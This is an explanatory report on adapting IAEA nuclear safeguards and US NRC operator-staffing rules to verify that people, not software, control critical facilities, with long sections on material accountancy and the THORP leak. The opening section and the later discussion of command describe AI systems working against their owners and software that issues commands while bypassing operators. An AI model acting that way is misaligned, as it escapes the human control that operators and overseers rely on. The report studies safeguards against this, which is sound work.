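# Nuclear safeguards as a model for verifying that human operators run critical facilities

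## What nuclear safeguards do, and why they are considered for limits on automation

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that dates from 1957, and its inspectors have worked inside countries' sensitive plants since 1962. That experience is relevant to the newer question of how one state could know that people, not software, run a facility in another. A group of states might agree to an operator requirement, a rule that certain facilities, such as power-grid control centres, reactors or weapons plants, must keep a stated number of qualified people on duty and that only those people may give certain commands. Any government could announce that it complies, so its rivals would want a way to check.

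The rule is meant to keep AI systems dependent on people. As long as they need people to keep the power on and the reactors cooled, a system that malfunctions or works against its owners cannot get far without human cooperation, and people who notice trouble can refuse to help or switch things off. Automating the last of those jobs would remove this safeguard, and restoring it would be slow because crews disperse and skills fade. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it is weaker where operators approve whatever the software recommends, since they add wage costs but very little safety. People also tire and make mistakes that software might avoid. The rule is therefore worthwhile only where the crew could still run the plant without the software's help.

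Keeping that margin is expensive, which tempts firms and states to cheat. A firm that secretly automates can undercut competitors who still pay for night shifts. A state that automates its weapons plants may get more output or a faster response, and it may suspect that its rivals have already done the same. Each party does best if the others keep their crews while it drops its own. Verification can remove the fear of falling behind an undetected cheat, but it can offset the gains from cheating only by making detection more likely.

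### The bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify that they keep this promise. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge to negotiate towards disarmament.

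The inspections rest on a second document, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each state without nuclear weapons must conclude with the IAEA. According to a 2024 IAEA brochure, the agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. It gives the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards, solely to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement with a model text from 1997, requires a state to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research that involves no nuclear material. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to places beyond those that hold declared material.

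### From declaration to conclusion

The state first sends the IAEA accounts of its nuclear material, design information for each facility and advance notice of transfers. These formal reports make up its declaration.

Inspectors then visit the plant and compare it with the design that the state submitted. They count and weigh items, hold radiation detectors against containers, and take small samples for analysis at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. They may also wipe surfaces for dust, since traces of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that the state never declared.

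How much inspection a state receives depends on how it could obtain material for a bomb, and how quickly. Analysts list the plausible routes and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term at two years or less, medium term at two to five, and long term beyond that. Short routes, and routes through the most sensitive material, get higher detection goals and more visits. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out a revised procedure for these estimates. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing enough material for one bomb, so that analysts working on different countries start from the same assumptions. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the method to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a clean evaluation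 record. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

In Vienna, a team for each state compares the state's declaration with inspection results, data from cameras and sensors, satellite images, scientific literature and information volunteered by other governments. The team asks the state to explain anything that does not fit. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion for each state and reports it to its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work.

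### The suspect owns the building

Throughout this cycle, the suspected cheat is the host state, where the facility is located. The state licenses the plant, often owns it, can instruct its staff, keeps the records, and issues the inspectors' visas. The IAEA says that most of the information it uses comes from the state under inspection, and only a very small part from third parties.

A national regulator who doubts a power company can demand its files, question its employees and revoke its licence, with the backing of courts and police. IAEA inspectors have no such powers over a government. The agency can measure, compare, ask again and finally report to its Board, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency therefore tries to hold some evidence that the host state did not produce, from its own seals and cameras and from samples analysed in its own laboratories.

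A rule requiring human operators would put inspectors in the same position as nuclear safeguards inspectors. The party being inspected, which may have something to hide, would supply the duty rosters, badge records and training certificates, as well as the operators themselves. If an inspector asked operators whether they really run the plant, they would be answering in front of their employer and might not feel free to tell the truth.

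### Correct and complete

To guard against such a party, safeguards specialists ask that a state's declaration be both correct, meaning that what the state has declared is true, and complete, meaning that it has declared everything it should have.

For its first decades, the IAEA was good at verifying declared nuclear material but poor at detecting undeclared material. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a state under comprehensive safeguards, had been running a secret weapons effort, partly concealed within its declared programme. The agency itself concluded that safeguards had worked well on declared material but that it had lacked the means to find the rest. The Additional Protocol was the main legal response.

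The agency's annual conclusions reflect this distinction. If a state has both agreements and the agency has finished its evaluation, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, which specialists call the broader conclusion. Otherwise, it can conclude this only for the declared material. In a statement to the Board on the results for 2025, the EU (2026) noted that 75 states had received the broader conclusion and that the agency was still evaluating 63 others with the same agreements. Another 32 states had no Additional Protocol in force and received the narrower conclusion, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the agency's statement for 2025 by the Egyptian news site El Balad.

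The IAEA drew no conclusion for a further 11 states. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of protocol that suspends their duty to send a first full report and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA drew conclusions about such states for years, but it has stopped because it says it cannot support them without the report and the right to inspect. The agency may also withhold judgement on part of a country's stock. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) expressed "grave concern" that it had done so for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

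Applied to staffing, a declaration would be correct if the crew on the roster was in the room and at the controls. To be complete, it would also have to cover every other way of running the plant, and there should be none, whether through a remote terminal, software that sends commands without going through the operators, or a second control room. Completeness would probably be harder to verify here too. A camera can show that four people sat at a console, but the footage would look the same if a cable bypassed the console.

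### How much, how soon, how surely

The IAEA uses a threshold called the significant quantity because no inspectorate can guarantee that it will detect the loss of a single gram. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. In 2023, the agency had 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material of all kinds under safeguards.

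Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, and therefore how often they visit. They are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran's government of the one-month goal and told it that verification of its declared highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

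That leaves the detection probability, the chance that inspectors would discover a diversion of a given size. An invented example shows how it works. A store holds 100 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a cheat who wants 8 kg has to empty four. An inspector picks *n* cans at random and measures them. The chance that she misses all four empty ones is

(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)(98 − *n*)(97 − *n*) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97).

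If she measures 44 cans, she has about a 91 per cent chance of catching the cheat. If she measures six, the chance is 22 per cent. Measuring less than half the store therefore gives strong assurance, provided he cannot guess which cans she will pick and her detector always recognises an empty one. A cleverer cheat would take 80 g from every can, leaving each one 4 per cent short. Picking cans at random does not help against him, because they are all short by the same amount. Whether she catches him depends on how accurately she can measure.

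Detection can be useful without being certain. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements aims both to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in a timely way and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Even a modest chance of exposure may deter a government with a great deal to lose.

Nobody has set equivalent figures for staffing, and doing so would be harder. The 8 kg figure has a basis in physics, but no comparable fact determines how many hours without a crew make a power grid dangerous, so the parties would have to negotiate a number. The right timeliness goal depends on what they fear. Detection within a month would be quick enough for a gradual loss of trained operators, but too late to stop software that takes control and does its damage in an afternoon.

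### The size of the inspectorate

The organisation that does this work is small. The IAEA says it has a core group of "over 275" inspectors. According to its fact sheet for 2023, the whole safeguards department had 848 staff from 95 countries, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions.

The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. Its annual report for that year counted more than 3,150 field activities at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. Most of the 2025 figures below come from a video that the agency showed at a conference in Vienna, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of facilities for 2025 is from El Balad.

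| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,367 | more than 1,400 |
| Field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Commercial satellite images | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

(The two accounts of 2025 differ by one on the number of states, 190 against 191. North Korea, which has an agreement but admits no inspectors, probably explains it.)

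The agency has more places to monitor but visits them slightly less, and it buys far more satellite images. Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, and the loss of access in Iran may account for some of the drop in visits. Still, these changes are what one would expect from a department short of resources, and Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, spoke of limited resources when he presented the 2025 results.

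Periodic inspection suits nuclear material better than control-room staffing. In 2023 inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of about ten and a half days per facility or location, or less than 3 per cent of the year. Sensitive plants get much more attention than small stores. These visits can be enough for plutonium, because a can that an inspector sealed in March should still be there in April. But an inspector who arrives after a control room was left unstaffed for an hour cannot observe that absence.

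The IAEA also has too few inspectors to station them in every control room. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so all its inspectors, with no other duties, could keep one observer in each of about fifty control rooms. Verification would have to rely mostly on records and instruments, as it already does for nuclear material.

### Five techniques, and whether anyone applies them to staffing

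The IAEA makes its inspection days go further with these techniques:

- Material accountancy compares a plant's books with what inspectors measure, much as an auditor checks a bank.
- Seals and cameras show whether anyone opened or moved something between visits.
- Unattended sensors take measurements with no inspector present, and some transmit them to Vienna.
- Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that spares inspectors from measuring everything again.
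- Short-notice access brings inspectors to a place before the host state has had long to rearrange it.

The IAEA's safeguards agreements cover nuclear material and the associated facilities and equipment, but not staffing. The phrase "exclusive purpose" in the comprehensive agreement rules out a second mandate. An inspector might be alarmed to find a control room unmanned, but if all the material was accounted for, the absence of a crew would not by itself be a breach.

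Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, commit to having enough qualified staff for all safety-related work at their nuclear installations. They submit national reports on this, which the other parties review at periodic meetings, but the convention does not provide for inspectors to count the operators on a shift. The idea that safeguards techniques could verify an operator requirement is therefore inferred from their use on nuclear material. The closest detailed proposal comes from arms control, where researchers have suggested that states keep tamper-evident records for remotely operated weapons so they could later prove that a person gave the order to fire.

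## The rule to be verified: operators in a reactor control room

The United States already requires every nuclear power plant to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, published the numbers in July 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They were meant to ensure that enough people would be on hand in normal operation and in emergencies. According to the NRC's *Task HF1*, a summary of the work on shift staffing, the preparation included a survey of how American and foreign utilities staffed plants of different sizes and layouts. States negotiating a treaty could start from the same kind of evidence.

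### Who has to be where

The NRC licenses operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct them. For sites with one or two reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* sets these minimum crews:

| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
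| One | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two | – | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 3 senior operators, 4 operators |

A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling. The staffing numbers apply to the whole site, and fewer people have to be in the control room. While a reactor is running, one senior operator must be in the room at all times, and another licensed person must be "at the controls" of each reactor that contains fuel. With two reactors, three of the five people required on site must be in the room. The NRC said it wanted a second senior operator so that the shift supervisor could walk around the plant without leaving the control room understaffed.

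The rule also allows only licensed operators, and trainees under their supervision, to manipulate the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations defines controls as the apparatus that directly affects a reactor's power or its reactivity, which is a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, staff need the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls to use other equipment that can affect the power indirectly, such as a pump that feeds water to the steam generators.

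The phrase "at the controls" needed explaining, so the NRC issued a guide to it, *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976). It announced the guide's third revision in a *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2008).

### What counts as absence

The Code of Federal Regulations lets a plant fall temporarily below the required staffing on site, under criteria in its licence's technical specifications. It makes no such exception for the people who must be in the control room and at the controls. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven lapses at six American plants between 1992 and 1994, which together lasted about 35 minutes. In the shortest, at the H. B. Robinson plant, all the licensed operators stepped out of the "at the controls" area for five to ten seconds with the reactor at full power. In the longest, at Byron, where one control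 room serves two reactors, the only senior operator in the room left to look into an equipment problem, and the room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes.

Several of these cases were misunderstandings. At Hope Creek, a supervisor and the shift technical adviser, whose job is to help the crew diagnose faults, left by different doors. Both were licensed senior operators, and each thought the other was staying. Plants responded with discipline and training, and some put clips or bands on security cards to remind operators not to walk out. In some cases, the NRC took enforcement action against the company and individual operators.

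The notice records how five of the seven lapses were discovered, and each time somebody at the plant noticed. At Hope Creek, the remaining operators paged the technical adviser, who returned within three minutes. At Byron, a colleague called the control room and asked for a man who was not there. This is good evidence that a crew trying to comply will catch its own mistakes, sometimes within seconds. It is not evidence that a crew would report an absence its government had ordered, because the same people would then have reason to keep quiet.

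The lapse at Shearon Harris, in North Carolina, would have been the hardest for an outsider to spot, because someone was at every station. For about four minutes in November 1994, both operators on shift were out of the control room while the plant was producing power. A senior operator was still there with three unlicensed trainees, who were stationed at the reactor controls, the controls for the rest of the plant and the senior operator's desk.

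### How the regulator knows

The NRC stations resident inspectors in offices at the plants. They can enter the control room unannounced, and the plant's staff may not warn colleagues that they are coming. But an inspector who spends an hour in the control room every working day observes only about 3 per cent of the year.

For the remaining hours, the NRC depends on records and on what it knows about the operators. It licenses each one individually. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licence is non-transferable and covers only specified controls at a named facility. Operators who stop working regular shifts may not automatically return to the controls. Under *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*, a plant has 30 days to report that an operator has left, moved permanently to another job or become permanently disabled. The NRC therefore has its own list of each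 plant's licensed operators and can compare it with shift logs and badge records.

A foreign inspectorate would have neither advantage. The IAEA has too few inspectors to keep one at every plant, and the list of qualified people would come from the host state, which examines and licenses the operators. If that state ran short of qualified operators, it could license unqualified ones.

### Fewer operators, and perhaps none on site

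The NRC has considered exceptions to the staffing table for two decades. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) advised its staff on how to judge them. The best-known case is NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactor modules to be run together from one control room. In 2015 it proposed six licensed operators for up to twelve modules. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), this plan would have kept an operator at the controls at all times but would not have met the staffing table. The table has no column for more than two reactors in one room.

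In 2020 NuScale asked to run up to twelve modules with an even smaller crew of one operator and two senior operators. Its revised plan also drops the shift technical adviser, a post that the NRC created after Three Mile Island. The NRC's staff approved the plan, calling their approach the first of its kind and a shift from existing practice.

The staffing table requires an average of two and a half people per reactor when two run from a shared control room, while NuScale's plan averages a quarter of a person per module. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the modules are small. Six modules of NuScale's newer design produce about 462 megawatts, according to the trade journal POWER Magazine, which is less than half the output of many single reactors. The table requires four people to run one of those larger reactors. A crew of three is therefore not especially small relative to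 the power produced. The bigger change is that the NRC accepted an analysis of what the crew has to do in place of a fixed number.

In 2026 the NRC made that reasoning available to new plants generally, through a licensing framework called Part 53. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) gives the framework's effective date as 29 April. Applicants under Part 53 propose their own staffing plan. If their plant depends on human action to control accidents, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to support the plan with human-factors analysis, the study of the tasks operators face and how well they can perform them. Once the NRC approves the plan, the plant must follow it.

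Part 53 has different operator rules for plants whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action in an accident. At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. The company operating the plant runs their training and examinations and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, reports their names to the NRC once a year. Even the national regulator would therefore depend more on the company's word about who is qualified.

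Part 53 also allows automatic load following, in which a plant changes its output in response to outside signals. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by another law firm, K&L Gates, the older rules do not allow this, and Part 53 allows it only under certain conditions. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists remote operation among the approaches that the framework contemplates, but that article is a secondary summary, and the rule itself still reserves the controls for operators. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant "may not permit the manipulation of the controls" by anyone outside its licensed categories, with one stated exception.

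The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a separate proposal for microreactors and similar low-risk designs, goes further. It would let applicants include "off site or autonomous operation" and adjust staffing to match a smaller role for operators. POWER Magazine reported that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The proposal would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections, so the regulator would have fewer people on site at the plants most likely to have no crew.

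Part 57 is not yet law. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). In October the NRC finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called it the first major reactor rule completed under a presidential order of May 2025, which Part 57 would also help to carry out. The older rules may change too, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal in July.

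These changes would make a treaty harder to verify. A foreign inspector can check a fixed number by counting the operators, but to check a staffing plan she would have to evaluate an engineering argument or trust that the host state's regulator had done so. The NRC also asks only whether a plant is safe with fewer people, whereas the parties to an operator requirement would want people there even if the reactor were safe without them, to keep automated systems dependent on human cooperation. A crew not needed for safety may have little to do, and its role could then easily become a formality.

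### Four claims in one promise

A host state that promises to keep people in charge of a control room is making four separate claims:

- Presence: enough people are in the room.
- Qualification: they are the qualified people whom the host state has named.
- Command: the commands on an agreed list come from them.
- Judgement: they decide for themselves, and do not merely approve what software has decided.

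The American rule addresses the first three parts fairly directly and the last hardly at all. This division of the promise, and the judgments about what a foreign inspector could see of each part, are inferences from that rule, and the NRC has not proposed them.

Presence is the easiest to observe, because anyone standing in the doorway or watching camera footage can count people. The difficulty, again, is that a visit shows staffing only while the inspector is there. An inspector at Byron half an hour before the lapse, or half an hour after it ended, would have found the room properly staffed.

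An inspector can partly check whether operators are qualified by comparing faces and badges with the declared list, which would have exposed the trainees at Shearon Harris. She cannot judge competence by watching a quiet night shift, when a trained operator and an impostor might both sit and look at screens. Testing the crew on a fault in a simulator would help, provided that she chose the fault and that the people tested were the ones who work the shifts.

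Command is much harder to check from inside the room. An inspector can see an operator press a key, but she cannot see whether that key moved the control rods or whether a program sent the same signal from elsewhere. In load following, which is legal, an outside signal can change the plant's output while a fully qualified crew is at its posts. To check whether the crew is in command, she would need to examine wiring, software and records. Researchers have worked on records of human commands for weapons, but not for power plants.

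A ban on all automatic action would be dangerous. Reactors have systems that shut them down when a reading crosses a safety limit, often faster than a person could react. The parties would therefore have to list the commands that only people may give and leave protective actions such as emergency shutdown to machines.

Nobody can observe judgement directly, and an operator who checks a recommendation and agrees with it presses the same button as one who accepts it without reading it. The closest American wording is "knowledge and consent", together with a definition of an active operator as someone who carries out the duties of the post and is responsible for them. A regulator can use this wording to hold a person to account afterwards, but it doesn't specify anything an inspector could measure.

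The inspector could look at how often the crew rejects the software's recommendations, but a crew that approves everything may have good software. Suppose the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations, independently each time, and that a careful crew catches every error. The chance that this crew has nothing to reject in 100 recommendations is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In 500 recommendations it is less than 1 per cent. A long record without a rejection would therefore be suspicious, but only if the inspector knew the software's error rate. A host state that expected the test could also have its crew stage a few rejections.

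A better test would be to plant bad recommendations in a simulator, or to have the crew run the plant for a shift with the advisory software switched off. Either would show whether the operators can decide for themselves, but not whether they do so on an ordinary night, because people who perform well for an examiner may still approve every recommendation the next day.

Having operators in the control room does little good unless they can control the plant. Five qualified people watching software run a plant might notice trouble and raise the alarm, but they could not stop the software without working controls.

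### An illustrative control room

The control room is invented and serves as a common test case for the inspection techniques. It has five posts, two for senior operators and three for operators, which matches the American minimum for two reactors run from one room. It is stricter than American law in requiring all five people to be in the room at all times. Anyone who wants to leave must first hand over to another qualified person.

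A crew-hour is an hour during which qualified people occupy every post, so full compliance means 365 × 24 = 8,760 crew-hours a year, or 1,095 eight-hour shifts. With five people on duty, that takes 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 operator-hours. At about five people per post, the host state would have to name 25 operators, each working 1,752 hours a year, and an inspector could reasonably learn to recognise all of them by face.

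Operator-hours measure the amount of work, and crew-hours measure how long the plant kept to the rule. If one operator is missing for an hour, the plant loses one of its 43,800 operator-hours, but it loses a whole crew-hour because one post was empty. If all five are missing for that hour, it loses five operator-hours and still only one crew-hour. Under a strict reading of the rule, the plant would lose a full crew-hour for an 18-second slip like one the NRC recorded at Hope Creek, so the parties would probably agree to ignore gaps of up to a few minutes.

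The host state also declares a list of commands that only the crew may give:

- raising a reactor's power
- restarting a reactor after an automatic shutdown
- bypassing a protection system

The list excludes automatic shutdown, because waiting for a person could make an accident worse. It also excludes the command to transfer these powers to software or a remote terminal. A crew that gave that command once would never need to give another, so the host state promises that nobody can make such a transfer.

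## Accounting for plutonium at reprocessing plants, and whether working hours can be accounted for

Material accountancy checks whether a plant's measured stocks and flows of nuclear material add up over a period. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) calls it the agency's basic verification measure, with cameras and seals as a backup. In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency assured its Board that accountancy would remain central to its work. A duty roster resembles a ledger, so staffing might seem suited to the same method.

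Accountancy is hardest at reprocessing plants, which chop up used reactor fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the uranium and waste. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies one by one at a reactor, but in a reprocessing plant the plutonium is dissolved for much of the process, in pipes and tanks behind thick concrete. Operators automate such plants to save money and protect workers from radiation, but the IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling may also make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

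### How a plant balances its books

For accounting, a plant is divided into material balance areas. Staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves each area and take stock of what is inside. They measure at key measurement points, where the material is in a suitable form. In a reprocessing plant, the most important of these is the input accountancy tank, which receives the dissolved fuel. Staff measure the volume of liquid in the tank, analyse a sample to find the plutonium concentration, and multiply the two to get the amount of plutonium received.

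Nobody measures the fuel's plutonium accurately until the fuel reaches that tank. Before then, the reactor's owner has only calculated the amount from how the fuel was used. Specialists call the gap between the owner's figure and the plant's measurement the shipper-receiver difference.

The book stock is what should be in the area: the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments. Usually once a year, the operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment and measures the physical stock, which is what is really there. Subtracting the physical stock from the book stock gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

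MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including waste. Its book stock is then 400 kg. If the stocktaking finds 390 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity, the 8 kg that could be enough for a bomb, but it may be only measurement error. Even with honest measurements, the MUF is almost never exactly zero, and in some years it is negative, meaning that the stocktaking found more plutonium than the books show.

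The operator supplies all these figures, so inspectors also take their own measurements. Their radiation detectors are accurate to within a few per cent, which is enough to show that a large part of a container's contents is missing. To detect the removal of small amounts over a long time, they need chemical analysis of samples, which the IAEA says is typically accurate to better than 1 per cent.

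In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated the agency's research on reprocessing safeguards, compared the inspector to a bank examiner, who checks that nobody has falsified the financial statement the bank draws up. He thought the IAEA was too preoccupied with falsification, since there is little reason to search the accounts for a falsification of 8 kg of plutonium if even honest accounts could not reveal a loss of that size.

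### How much can go missing

If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a combined uncertainty of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the MUF will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three.

The inspectorate has to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when no plutonium is missing, it must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would raise the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, a loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs.

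If nothing were stolen, the chance of an alarm would be 5 per cent. The theft of 8 kg would raise it to about 6 per cent, and the theft of 80 kg to about 26 per cent. A single annual balance could detect the loss of 8 kg reliably only if the combined error were about 0.03 per cent.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reported that Miller had calculated the smallest detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant as 246 kg. Miller also warned that instruments poorly measure the plutonium left in waste, such as the metal tubes that held the fuel. He considered the IAEA's detection goals a fair test of whether safeguards worked, and concluded that safeguards at large plutonium plants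 failed it.

The IAEA already knew that it could not meet the goals at such plants. It judged their accounts by a looser standard, based on what measurements could realistically detect. For a large plant the standard was 250 kg, according to Lovett, and it rested on estimates from the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s, the agency decided against tightening it, arguing that this would penalise operators for measuring well. The inspection criteria, revised in 1991, no longer included the standard. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, noted that some people saw this as a move to stricter accounting, but suggested that it could also have been meant to hide an embarrassing number.

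### Can more frequent accounts solve the problem?

Lovett also thought the safeguards of 1990 were ineffective at reprocessing plants, but he believed they could be made to work and that the main obstacles were political. He thought 0.3 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the error operators could achieve. That would reduce the detectable loss to about 75 kg, which he called "not worth a gold star".

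His main proposal was to check the plutonium accounts against measurements every few days, a method known as near-real-time accountancy. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks between process steps. Staff can measure the volume and concentration in those tanks without stopping the plant. If 8,000 kg passes through in 50 working weeks, the weekly flow is 160 kg, and a 1 per cent error is 1.6 kg. Ignoring errors in measuring the tanks themselves, a weekly check could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. Lovett cited a more cautious estimate of 18 kg.

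Slow theft is harder to detect. A thief who spreads 8 kg over 50 weeks takes 160 g a week, far too little for any single balance to reveal. Statisticians therefore follow the running total of the MUF and test whether its slope changes. How well this works depends on the kind of error. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation for the year is about 11 kg. If they come from one badly calibrated instrument, they all have the same sign and can add up to 80 kg, as in the annual balance. Theft of the same amount every week from the first day can also look like a calibration error, because the slope never changes. Lovett cited an estimate of 24 kg over a year for slow losses and expected better instruments to reduce it to 8 kg.

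Fifteen years later, Lyman saw little sign that instruments had improved. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants, the figure Miller had used. A full stocktaking takes about a week, so weekly balances have to rely on readings taken while the plant runs, and Lyman doubted that these readings were good enough.

Other techniques supplement accountancy. Process monitoring records levels, temperatures and flows in the plant, which can show that liquid is going where it should not. Cameras and seals cover the routes by which plutonium could leave, so a thief has to get the 8 kg past them as well as hide the loss in the measurement error. This is a strong reply to Miller, because a camera may catch a theft too small for the accounts to show. But a camera cannot measure how much is missing, and it does not help if the thief finds a route that nobody thought to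 watch.

Rokkasho was meant to combine these methods at full scale. Specialists from several countries had been working on its safeguards since the early 1990s, and Lyman considered the result state of the art, but he had two reservations. Its designers said that the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator, which a cheating state would withhold. The IAEA also shares a laboratory at the site with the operator, partly to save money, which creates opportunities for tampering. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the plant could meet the detection goals.

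Nobody has yet been able to test the system in commercial operation. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) reports that construction of the plant began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997, and that tests with real spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) attributes the 27th postponement, in 2024, largely to the regulator's concerns about earthquakes. The deadline is now the end of March 2027. The governor of the prefecture has said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again (*Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, Jiji Press, 2026), but the national government says the deadline stands.

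The operator's latest plan is to separate 3,200 kg of plutonium a year by fiscal year 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The plant would then be running at half its maximum capacity. With a 1 per cent error, an annual balance could reliably detect only losses of about 105 kg or more, which is still enough for 13 bombs.

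### The leak at THORP

These methods had an unplanned test at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England. In 2001, its operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), and the European inspectorate Euratom described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational". In 2005, enough plutonium for at least 20 bombs was found to have leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell at the plant.

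The leak came from a pipe that fed one of the accountancy tanks. These tanks hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh their contents, and they moved as they were stirred and emptied. The movement bent the pipe back and forth until it cracked where it entered the tank, according to Modern Power Systems.

The leak may have begun in July 2004. Around 15 January 2005 the pipe broke badly, and the plant's records show the liquid level and temperature in the cell rising rapidly, according to a US Department of Energy summary. Nobody acted on those readings. In March, BNFL's safeguards department noticed that the accountancy tank was receiving less material than the fuel should have contained. On 19 April the operators put a camera into the cell and saw the leak, according to Process Engineering's *‘Complacency’ exacerbated Thorp leak* (2005).

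By then about 83,000 litres had escaped, three and a half times the capacity of the tank it was supposed to enter. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives the liquid's contents as 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. All the liquid stayed inside the cell, the operator recovered it, and nobody was injured. The official inquiry nevertheless condemned "an alarm-tolerant culture", as reported in The Independent's *Damning report reveals series of safety lapses at Sellafield*.

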